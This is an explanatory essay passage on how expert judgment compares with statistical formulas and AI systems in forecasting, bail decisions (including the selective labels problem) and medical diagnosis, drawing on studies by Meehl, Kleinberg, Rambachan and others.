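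But the advantage is smaller for experts than for students. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the model did better in 42 of 52 prediction tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.10. There was no gain on four weather-forecasting tasks. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, so they have an unusually good chance to become consistent.

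The weights in a formula don't have to come from an expert. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended formulas whose weights nobody had optimized. One predicted whether a couple was happy by subtracting the number of times they argued from the number of times they had sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. These formulas also did better than both human judges and models of the judges.

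A small calculation shows why weights matter so little. Suppose test scores and school grades are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula gives the test twice the weight of the grades. A formula that weights them equally will rank people in nearly the same order, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The correlation between the two formulas is 4.5 / √(7 × 3), or about 0.98. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equal-weight formula has a correlation of 0.49.

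A model of an expert predicts better than the expert mostly because it applies the same rule to everyone, not because it has captured her judgment of how much each fact matters. A formula with cruder weights would be just as consistent. The expert's useful contribution is knowing which facts to look at and in which direction they count. Better weights still help a little. In Grove's 136 studies, formulas with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

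### Why the best score goes to a rate

Recht thinks the result can be explained without psychology. His argument, which he takes from standard decision theory, starts with N people. Each has a record x, which contains all the facts on the form, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives each person a prediction p, and a scoring rule S(p, y) sets the penalty for that prediction.

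People with identical records must get identical predictions, since the record is all the forecaster has. That lets Recht sort everyone into groups with the same record. If a group has n people and the event happens to a fraction q of them, the average cost for everyone is:

average cost = sum over groups of (n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The prediction for a group affects only the part in square brackets, and the only information about the people in that part is q. So the best prediction depends on the scoring rule and on how often the event happens to people with that record. Nothing else about them can improve the average unless somebody adds it to the record.

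The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, makes this concrete. It is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, (p − y)², so zero is perfect and lower is better. The part in brackets becomes:

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't do anything about q(1 − q). The other term disappears when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's actual rate. For a group in which 30% reoffend, the costs are:

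| Prediction | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 |
| "No" (0) for everyone | 0.30 |
| "Yes" (1) for a random 30%, "no" for the rest | 0.42 |

The forecaster in the last row predicts the right number of reoffenders, but her error is still doubled. She says yes 30% of the time and is wrong in 70% of those cases, which adds 0.21 to her error. She says no 70% of the time and is wrong in 30% of those cases, which adds another 0.21. The extra error is all noise, because she gives different answers for people with the same record.

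Whether experts or formulas do better can depend on the scoring rule, especially for yes-or-no answers. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) compared doctors with formulas for diagnosis. It concluded that their results probably differed because they drew the line between sick and healthy in different places. Which is better for a given disease therefore depends on how much each kind of error counts, as with bail.

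### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl himself raised the obvious objection to formulas, which is that an expert can notice something that isn't in the record. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who then learned that he had broken his leg that week and was in a hip cast would lower that estimate.

Noticing a clue that a formula lacks can make predictions much more accurate. Take 100 people with the same record, of whom 30 will reoffend. A formula that gives them all a 0.3 risk has a mean squared error of 0.21. Suppose a parole officer sees a clue that splits them into 20 people with a 90% risk and 80 with a 15% risk (which still makes 18 + 12 = 30 reoffenders). If she predicts 0.9 and 0.15, her mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.1275 = 0.12, over 40% lower than the formula's.

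But she has to judge correctly how informative the clue is. In the next table, her predictions stay at 0.9 and 0.15, and only how informative the clue actually is changes.

| The clue is worth | Actual rate among the 20 | Actual rate among the 80 | Officer's cost | Formula's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as she thinks | 90% | 15% | **0.12** | 0.21 |
| Half as much | 60% | 22.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
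| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | **0.21** |

In the middle row, the people she worries about reoffend at more than twice the rate of the others, so her clue is informative. But she overreacts to it, so she does no better than a formula that doesn't use it. If she wrote the clue down and the formula used the true rates of 60% and 22.5%, the error would fall to about 0.19.

Grove and Meehl argue that most supposed broken legs are closer to the bottom of this table. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and everyone knows how a hip cast would affect a person's plans. But a parole officer who senses that a prisoner has changed can be wrong both about the change and about what it predicts. People also remember the time when overruling the formula would have prevented a mistake and forget the times when it would have caused one.

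Their main argument is that when experts depart from a formula, they can't usually be right more often than wrong, because experts seldom do better than the formula overall. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Suppose they make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 30, and the formula gets 70 right overall while the expert gets 64. Then the expert was right in only 12 of the 30 disagreements.

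Grove and Meehl admit that this doesn't show experts are bad at spotting broken legs. Some disagreements happen because the expert has noticed something unusual, but many happen only because she weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose 6 of the 30 disagreements were apparent broken legs, and she was right in 5 of those but in only 7 of the other 24. If she followed the formula except in those six cases, she would get 74 right, more than she or the formula would get alone. If she gave up her own judgment in those six cases but kept it in the other 24, she would get only 60 right. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should override a formula only when the reason is very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested how well this worked.

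Many of the later studies also can't show whether extra information lets experts predict better than a formula. Most of the tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected used written profiles, so the expert saw little or nothing that the formula lacked. A study like the one of college counsellors is better evidence, because the counsellors met the students and could notice things the formula left out. They used what they learned in the interviews too poorly to predict better than the formula.

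### Whether the contest is rigged

Recht calls Meehl's contest "a rigged game". He argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, statistics will win almost by definition, because the best prediction is itself a statistic.

That overstates what his derivation proves. Nobody could draw up the ideal table of rates without first seeing all the outcomes. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow about two million different records, and he had 3,000 parolees, so almost no record had enough past cases to give a useful rate. He had to guess how to combine the facts, as the psychiatrists did, and he chose to count them. The derivation doesn't guarantee that counting will beat a psychiatrist. It also assumes that both sides have the same facts, and in most of the studies the experts had more. The scoring allowed them to win, as the officer with the good clue does, so their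 usual failure to do so is evidence about how people judge.

Recht also objects to averages because people care about what happens in their own case, not on average. Grove and Meehl have a good answer to part of this. Imagine that a dictator makes you play Russian roulette and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and another with five. You would choose the first even though you will play only once. A defendant who knows nothing special about his own case has the same reason to want whichever method is wrong less often. But a defendant who knows an unusual fact about his case that the formula leaves out has good reason to want a person to look at it, even if having people review every case would make the average result worse.

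Recht has a stronger argument about which questions are used to compare experts with formulas. Someone has to reduce a case to a question with a few possible outcomes before a formula can answer it. Whether a defendant will come back to court can be put that way, but whether it would be fair to jail him while his children are at home cannot. A doctor or judge may also have aims that the score leaves out. It would be a mistake to treat Meehl's evidence, which covers prediction, as evidence about the whole decision.

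Formulas can also go out of date. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Kuncel and colleagues doubt that this gives experts much of an advantage in hiring, because what makes a good manager has changed little and formulas still work well with wrong weights. Both can be right, because an old formula may still rank people sensibly after its risk estimates have become far too high or too low. But a court that releases everyone below a 20% risk needs accurate estimates as well as a sensible ranking.

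### Forecasting the news

Forecasting contests avoid some of these objections. The questions are about public events whose outcomes nobody knows when the contest starts, and everyone may use any information they can find. An expert who notices an unusual fact that a formula would leave out can therefore use it and get full credit for it.

In the best-known study of expert forecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Many of the questions were about whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did little better than someone who gave all three possibilities equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Specialists did hardly any better in their own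 fields than well-informed outsiders did.

In later tournaments, Tetlock found a small group of people who, unlike the pundits, forecast well year after year. They gave precise probabilities, changed them often and found out how they had scored, which few pundits do. Showing that a machine matches the average pundit would therefore prove very little. A better test is to compare it with people who have a record of forecasting well.

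Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly given the same questions to professional forecasters and AI systems. In spring 2025 the professionals were clearly better, by about 20 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, reports that the gap had almost closed by spring 2026. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie.

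Metaculus computes these points from the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer 61% and giving it 50%, while a lead of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between 50.1% and 50%. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to the news agency AFP.

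These results are more relevant to today's choices than a points table from 1928, because the AI systems read text and can search for the unusual fact themselves. Meehl assumed that a person would have to notice the broken leg and write it down. A language model can find such a fact in a news report or a patient's file, once somebody has recorded it. Experts' remaining advantage is smaller and comes from facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a defendant behaves at a hearing.

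A tie between two teams of ten differs from a tie between one judge and one model, because averaging removes much of the noise from both teams' predictions. Few courts have ten professional forecasters, and most judges have had far less practice at making predictions and getting feedback on them. The questions also differ. On a forecasting site, the outcome eventually becomes known whatever anyone predicted, but when a court jails a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

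## Bail decisions and outcomes that are only partly seen

Researchers call the missing outcomes of jailed defendants the selective labels problem, because a record has an outcome, or label, only if an earlier decision allowed one to occur. This makes it hard to compare judges with algorithms, since outcomes are missing for defendants whom a judge jailed but an algorithm would have released.

### A hundred unknown outcomes

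Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and jails 300. Of those released, 140 miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also release 700 defendants, but the judge released only 600 of them.

| | People | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 600 | 90 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would jail | 100 | 50 |
| Judge jails, algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
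| Judge and algorithm both jail | 200 | None under either |

The judge has 140 failures. The algorithm would have 90, plus however many of the 100 people in the third row would have failed if released. It does better than the judge only if that number is below 50. Nobody knows the number because all 100 were in jail, so from the records, the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 90 to 190.

The records lack outcomes only for defendants whom judges detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem with small loans. Repayment records showed whether a borrower defaulted when a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there was no repayment to check when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved.

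One way to fill the gap is to assume that the 100 people would have failed at the same rate as the 600 whom both would release, which was 15%. The algorithm would then have 105 failures, a quarter fewer than the judge. But the judge met these defendants and may have jailed them because of information the algorithm lacked, such as a broken-leg fact. If they were therefore more than 3.3 times as likely to fail as the 600, the algorithm would have more failures than the judge.

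### Aims that the score leaves out

Even if only 15 of the 100 would have failed, the algorithm might not be better. The people it would newly jail might include 40 who are raising young children, compared with 5 among those it would newly release. Switching would then prevent 35 failures and jail 35 more parents. If the extra harm of jailing a parent is as bad as one failure, the switch gains nothing. The judge may have foreseen the failures and released the parents anyway.

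Economists call these aims omitted payoffs because the researcher's measure of success leaves them out, even though the person deciding had them. They are less of a problem for bail than for most decisions because the law restricts what a judge may consider. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose bail for this reason in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. A judge passing sentence must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than she did would not necessarily lead to better sentences.

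An omitted payoff, meaning a goal the analysis leaves out, can also be a bad reason for a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. These judges may have been protecting themselves from blame. That would not be a prediction mistake, but a defendant detained because an election was near would not have received the judge's best judgment.

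### What a lenient colleague reveals

Courts often assign bail cases to whichever judge is on duty, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants, just as asylum judges see similar applicants. Some judges release more defendants than others, and a lenient judge's records show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

In the example, suppose the 100 people with unknown outcomes all came from a group of 400 with low recorded risk. The judge released the other 300, and 45 of them failed. A more lenient colleague gets 400 similar defendants, releases 380 and sees 65 failures. If he had also released the 20 he jailed, anywhere from none to all of them would have failed, so his 400 include between 65 and 85 people who would fail if released. Apart from luck, the same must be true of the first judge's 400. She has already seen 45 of them fail, which leaves between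 20 and 40 among the 100 she jailed. That is fewer than 50, so the algorithm would have had fewer failures than the judge, whatever she noticed about those defendants.

The calculation works only if defendants are assigned to judges in a way that is as good as random, defendants behave the same way whichever judge releases them, and at least one judge releases enough defendants to keep the range narrow. If the colleague had released only 320 people and seen 50 failures, the range would be from 5 to 85, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

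Some studies also assume that strict judges are harsher towards everyone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this can go wrong, using imaginary judges who decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 59% of people liable and another finds 51%, so the first seems stricter. But the first finds 5% of the careful people liable, while the second finds 45% of them liable. These judges differ mostly in skill, and a researcher who mistook that for strictness could draw the wrong conclusions. The range of 20 to 40 doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes only from counting failures and people in jail.

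### New York judges and a simulated algorithm

The most influential comparison, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), covers 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants' ages, charges and criminal records to predict who would miss court. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, the outcome that New York law told judges to consider.

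The simulation releases people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. The same assumption gave the algorithm 105 failures in the invented example, and it fails if judges jail people for good reasons that the records don't contain. The working paper reports similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about those reasons, but the two headline figures are still the least secure part of the study.

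A different test doesn't need the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those they released missed court. Perhaps the judges knew the risk and thought jail was worse. If so, stricter judges should differ from lenient ones only in how much risk they accept, and the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release.

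Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 83% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had chosen by predicted risk, the additional defendants it jailed could all have come from the riskiest 12%. Only a third did, and the rest were spread across lower-risk defendants. The researchers then let the algorithm choose whom to jail among the people the most lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes.

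| Compared with the most lenient judges | Extra defendants in jail (percentage points) | Fall in missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Next group of judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm with the same extra jailing | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm with the same fall in missed court | 2.8 | 9.9% |

Averaged over all four stricter groups, the algorithm needed about half as much extra jailing as the judges to get the same result. This is stronger evidence than the headline simulation, but it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using private information, because the algorithm starts with the people the lenient judges chose to release.

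The researchers also looked for omitted payoffs, which are goals judges might care about most but the algorithm wasn't designed to meet, such as preventing violence or limiting how many Black and Hispanic defendants go to jail. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. The researchers could not check goals that depend on facts missing from the data, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

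Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, also did better than the judges, although machine learning increased the gain by about a quarter. A model trained to copy the judges' own decisions also beat them by a wide margin, as models of experts often do. So the judges' departures from their usual pattern added more noise than information. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the simulated gains were smaller but still large, with 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

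### Mistakes that no private information could excuse

These results describe judges as a group. According to Rambachan (2022), a draft paper on testing judges individually, comparing an algorithm with the pooled decisions of all judges requires strong assumptions. The judges must have the same aims and equally good private information, and they must consider it equally bad to jail any defendant.

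Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks instead whether any private information could make a judge's decisions sensible. Suppose the judge in the example jails everyone whose risk she thinks is above some threshold. If her predictions are accurate, then in any group, the people she releases should fail at a rate below that threshold, and the people she jails would have failed at a rate above it. But she released 100 high-risk people, of whom 50% failed, and jailed 100 low-risk people, of whom at most 40% would have failed. If she released no one else from the high-risk group, no threshold fits both decisions. Private information about the defendants can't explain this, because the 40% is an upper limit however she chose whom to jail.

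An apparent mistake could reflect another aim, such as keeping parents out of jail. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact about a defendant might affect how much the judge minds jailing him, researchers can never show that she made a mistake. To test for mistakes, they therefore have to specify which facts may affect her aims and treat the rest as relevant only to risk. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tried four versions of this test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in all.

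| What may affect the judge's aims | Judges who make systematic mistakes about missed court |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded facts | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 (32%) |

These numbers are corrected for the risk of false alarms when testing 25 judges at once. Without that correction, 12 to 14 judges fail. At least 20% is a cautious estimate, because every doubt about what judges could see is resolved in their favor, so a judge who passes the test may still predict badly.

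The researchers identify one way the result could be wrong. An unrecorded fact would have to make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make jailing that defendant more harmful. A single parent with no childcare might be an example, since she could struggle to get to court and her children would suffer if she were jailed. A judge who releases many such parents could fail the test without making any bad predictions.

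The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Each judge's clearest mistakes involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the middle of the range, all 25 judges passed. For the typical judge who failed before the correction, the errors were about as harmful as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of released defendants who miss court.

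Where judges make mistakes affects which decisions a court should automate. Rambachan estimated that automating only the decisions at the two extremes, and only for judges who make systematic mistakes there, would do at least as well as leaving them to the judges. It could improve a combined score for missed court appearances and detention by up to 20%, even under pessimistic assumptions about the unseen outcomes. Automating every decision could worsen that score by up to 25%, depending on how it weights each type of error. So even if a judge is clearly wrong about some defendants, an algorithm may not be better for all of them.

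### When judges overrule the tool

Courts that use a risk tool usually let the judge override its recommendation. This helps if judges do so only when they know something important.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the US to give bail judges a risk tool. The judges often overrode it, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

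Comparing the number of failures under each judge with the number under the tool would be unfair to lenient judges, because they release more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 13 of them fail, while the tool would release 70, of whom 10 would fail. The researchers therefore adjust the tool's cut-off so that it also releases 80. If 11 of those would fail, the judge is worse than the tool at telling which defendants will fail, and if 15 would fail, she is better. If she overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people, both would have 13 failures.

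The adjusted tool would release some people whom she jailed, so selective labels are a problem here too. The researchers again relied on courts assigning cases almost at random. Among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, they looked at how misconduct changed between stricter and more lenient judges, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This method gives a single estimate, while the counting method gives a range, but the estimate is right only if the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judge. Several ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

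At equal release rates, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the tool. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes.

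Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, but they were not noticeably more experienced or lenient than the other judges, or different in their politics. They overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the tool lacked. A model that predicts each judge's decisions from the recorded facts did worse than the better judges, which suggests that they had useful information beyond those facts. The model did better than the other judges, who made worse decisions when they departed from their own habits.

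Angelova and colleagues also found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges jailed many more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, and they were more likely to order treatment or counselling.

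This part of the study is only suggestive, because it compares a small group of good judges with everyone else. Still, it is some of the best evidence that a few people exercise useful judgment about individual defendants. It also shows that citing those few to justify overrides in general would be misleading. A court that wanted to keep the good overrides would have to measure each judge's record, because years on the bench and apparent confidence would not identify the right judges.

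### A trial in which the judge did better

By contrast, in the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the judge did better than the tool alone and gained little from its advice.

Randomizing the advice solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge gets advice on 500 randomly chosen defendants and no advice on another 500. Nobody knows how many in each group would stay out of trouble if released, but the number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 300 defendants who stay out of trouble without advice and 290 with it, the advice must have caused about ten more unnecessary bail orders. Researchers can work this out without knowing which defendants were affected.

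Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of the advice without guessing any outcomes. When they counted any arrest for a new crime as a failure, they found that the advice left the share of wrong decisions unchanged. It also had no clear effect on unnecessary bail or on arrests after release, and the estimates were fairly precise.

The researchers could only estimate a range for how the tool would have performed alone, but a rough calculation shows why even that range counted against it. The judge, deciding without advice, released 195 people on a signature although the tool recommended cash bail. Police arrested about a quarter of the trial's defendants for a new crime. If the rate was the same for these 195, about 146 of them were not arrested for a new crime, and cash bail would have been unnecessary for them. The judge also ordered cash bail in 89 cases against the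 tool's recommendation. Even if all 89 orders were unnecessary, the tool would have imposed at least 57 more unnecessary orders than the judge.

We can't tell from the same numbers whether the judge or the tool would have missed more future crimes. Police rearrested about 49 people whom the judge released but for whom the tool would have required bail. Among the 89 people whom the tool would have released, anywhere from none to all might have committed a crime. So the tool could have missed anywhere from 49 fewer crimes than the judge to 40 more. The trial's formal analysis, which uses more information, also found a clear difference in unnecessary bail but not in missed crimes.

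The researchers also looked for a rule about when a judge should follow the tool. The best rule they found was to follow it only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. Even this rule would have improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the worst case. These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final analysis could differ.

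### Why the results differ

These studies can all be right because they measure different things. The comparisons in New York and the mid-Atlantic city hold the number of people in jail fixed, so they mostly test whether judges or algorithms rank defendants better. The Wisconsin trial tests the tool's recommendations at the threshold the county had chosen. In the 943 cases the judge decided without the tool's advice, the tool would have required cash bail 106 more times than the judge did. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make worse decisions if officials set its threshold too low.

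This probably matters more than how advanced the algorithm was. The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who fails than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The New York model scored 0.707. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools in common use, including the Public Safety Assessment. These scores come from different places and usually cover only people whom judges released, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the New York model was far better than these tools.

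Whether a tool does better than judges also depends on the court. If one judge in ten does better than the tool, a study that happens to include one of those judges will favour human judgment, and most courts will never know whether their own judges are typical. Many places also borrow or buy a tool built for a different population. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that a vendor's accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform locally. They add that places often introduce risk tools alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to tell whether the tool caused any fall in the jail population.

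Even for the same judges, the result can depend on which errors are counted and how much weight each one gets. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as failures, as well as missed court dates, the share of New York judges who made systematic mistakes rose from at least 20% to at least 64%. But these judges were legally required to consider only whether defendants would return to court, so a judge who followed the law would look bad on the wider measure. In Wisconsin, the evidence favoured the judge over the tool only if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.78 times as much as a missed new crime.

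Dyevre and Shahvaroughi fairly conclude from their review that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, and that giving judges a tool's advice has had modest effects at most. The most secure finding seems to be that many judges are poor at ranking defendants by risk. It is much less certain that a court would improve its decisions by handing them to whatever tool it already has.

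### What arrest records miss

All of these studies treat official records as the truth, which is a problem when the outcome is a new crime. Police leave many crimes unsolved and sometimes arrest innocent people, so the studies count a defendant who burgles a house without getting caught as a success and one arrested by mistake as a failure.

Police patrol some areas more than others, so they miss a larger share of crimes in some places. If they missed the same share everywhere, a model trained on arrests would underestimate every defendant's risk but still rank defendants correctly. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 commit a crime. If police catch 100 of the 200 in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 50 in the other, the model will rate defendants from the first as twice as likely to commit a crime, although the true rate is the same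 in both. More data collected the same way would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

Giving the model more facts about each person may not help either. The neighbourhood in this example helps predict arrests, so the model would keep it and make worse predictions about crime as a result. This counts against a widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that developers should use all the data they have because an algorithm can discard anything uninformative.

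This also biases the comparison with judges in the algorithm's favour, because the algorithm is trained to predict arrests and then scored on how well it predicts them. Suppose a judge realises that a young man's long record mostly reflects where he lives, and she releases him when the algorithm would have detained him. If police arrest him again for something minor, the study counts her decision as an error and the algorithm's as correct. Judges see the same arrest records, though, and may be just as misled by them. A comparison based on arrests can't show whether the judge or the algorithm better predicts actual danger.

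Missed court dates are easier to record, but they count someone who flees the state the same as someone who mixes up the date, though a text message might be enough to bring the second person back. Arrests for serious violence probably have fewer of these problems, since police have less choice about whether to respond. But they are rare, so a study needs a great many cases to compare judges on them. Among defendants whom New York judges released, 1.9% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery.

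### Ranges in place of guesses

Recent methods try to work out what researchers can conclude without the missing outcomes, which nobody can recover. The simplest is to calculate how different the jailed defendants would have to be to reverse a result. In the invented example, they would have to be 3.3 times as likely to fail as the people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release. Whether readers accept that the algorithm did better should depend on whether they think the judge could spot a difference that large. Rambachan and Ludwig ran a check of this kind on the New York judges. Many judges failed the test even on the assumption that jailed defendants could be up to about ten times as risky as similar released ones.

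Running a trial narrows the range further. D'Amour illustrates this with two groups of loan officers, one careful and one generous. The careful officers' records may reveal more borrowers who repay, and the generous officers' more who default. Using each group's records for the outcome they reveal best leaves fewer unknown outcomes than using either group's alone. Researchers can also work out afterwards what an algorithm would have decided in every past case, so they could test a language model from late 2026 on the Wisconsin data without letting it decide any real cases. The model would have to work from the recorded facts, and the result would again be a range.

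Two papers from late 2026 extend this approach. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study whether a tool in use could be more accurate for two groups of people, such as Black and white defendants, without treating the groups more unequally. They consider every possible pattern of missing outcomes. If the tool falls short of the best available compromise under every pattern, their method builds a replacement that, under every pattern, is more accurate for both groups and treats them no less equally. This guarantee applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and equality means that similar shares of both groups get each decision. Applications to real data are still in progress, so it isn't clear how often the method will find a replacement in a real court.

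*Hidden Tails* (2026) puts limits on the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, because an overall average can hide them. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, which could help a court decide where more evidence would be most useful. In bail, a court can collect a missing outcome only by releasing someone who would otherwise be in jail. It could do that most safely with low-risk defendants. Judges already disagree about these defendants, and the New York judges made some of their clearest mistakes with them.

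## Medical decisions, from right answers to healthier patients

Doctors are easier to compare with machines than bail judges are, because later tests often reveal which disease a patient had, regardless of the initial diagnosis. Researchers can therefore score a doctor and an AI model against the same answer. But a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works, and most studies stop well before measuring whether the patient benefited.

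Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient whose symptoms got worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lung. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working. An AI model with access to the records correctly suggested that the cause was heart inflammation from lupus, an autoimmune disease. Researchers could test this ability by giving a model written summaries of such cases or actual hospital records. They could also let doctors use the model, then measure either experts' ratings of the care or how many patients recover. AI most clearly outperforms doctors on written summaries, and there is little evidence so far that it makes patients healthier.

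### Written cases

Researchers have tested computers on published diagnostic puzzles since the 1950s. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, with hundreds of doctors on five sets of written cases. On 143 puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, and its first choice was right 52% of the time. For the three sets in the table, the doctors' scores come from earlier studies that used the same cases.

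| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores for explaining a diagnosis (20 cases) | 98% | 59% | Not tested | 35% |
| Median score for managing a patient's care (5 cases) | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Median score for diagnosis (6 cases) | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The 35% is for attending physicians, who have finished their training. Residents, who are still in training, got perfect scores 22% of the time.

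Some of these leads are less secure than they look. On the six diagnostic cases, the model's estimated lead over doctors without AI was 20 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 41. The 55-point lead on managing care is too big to be luck, but the scoring may explain part of it. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's response to the paper, argues that this lead can't be cleanly attributed to a better model. If markers give a point for each sensible step, a model that lists twenty steps can beat a doctor who writes down only the three she would take. The model also had no significant advantage in listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which may matter more to patients than the average score.

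Another set of cases involved estimating probabilities, such as the chance of heart disease after a positive test. The 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had answered these questions varied much more in their estimates than the models did. Audits find this kind of noise among judges and underwriters.

The person who writes up a case has already chosen which facts to include, so these tests mostly measure prediction and leave out much of the fact-gathering. *Sequential diagnosis* tests include more of it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's MAI-DxO system starts with a brief description of the patient and must ask for more facts and order medical tests, each of which has a price. It was about four times as accurate as experienced doctors. But those doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as Medical Economics' *When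 will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) points out.

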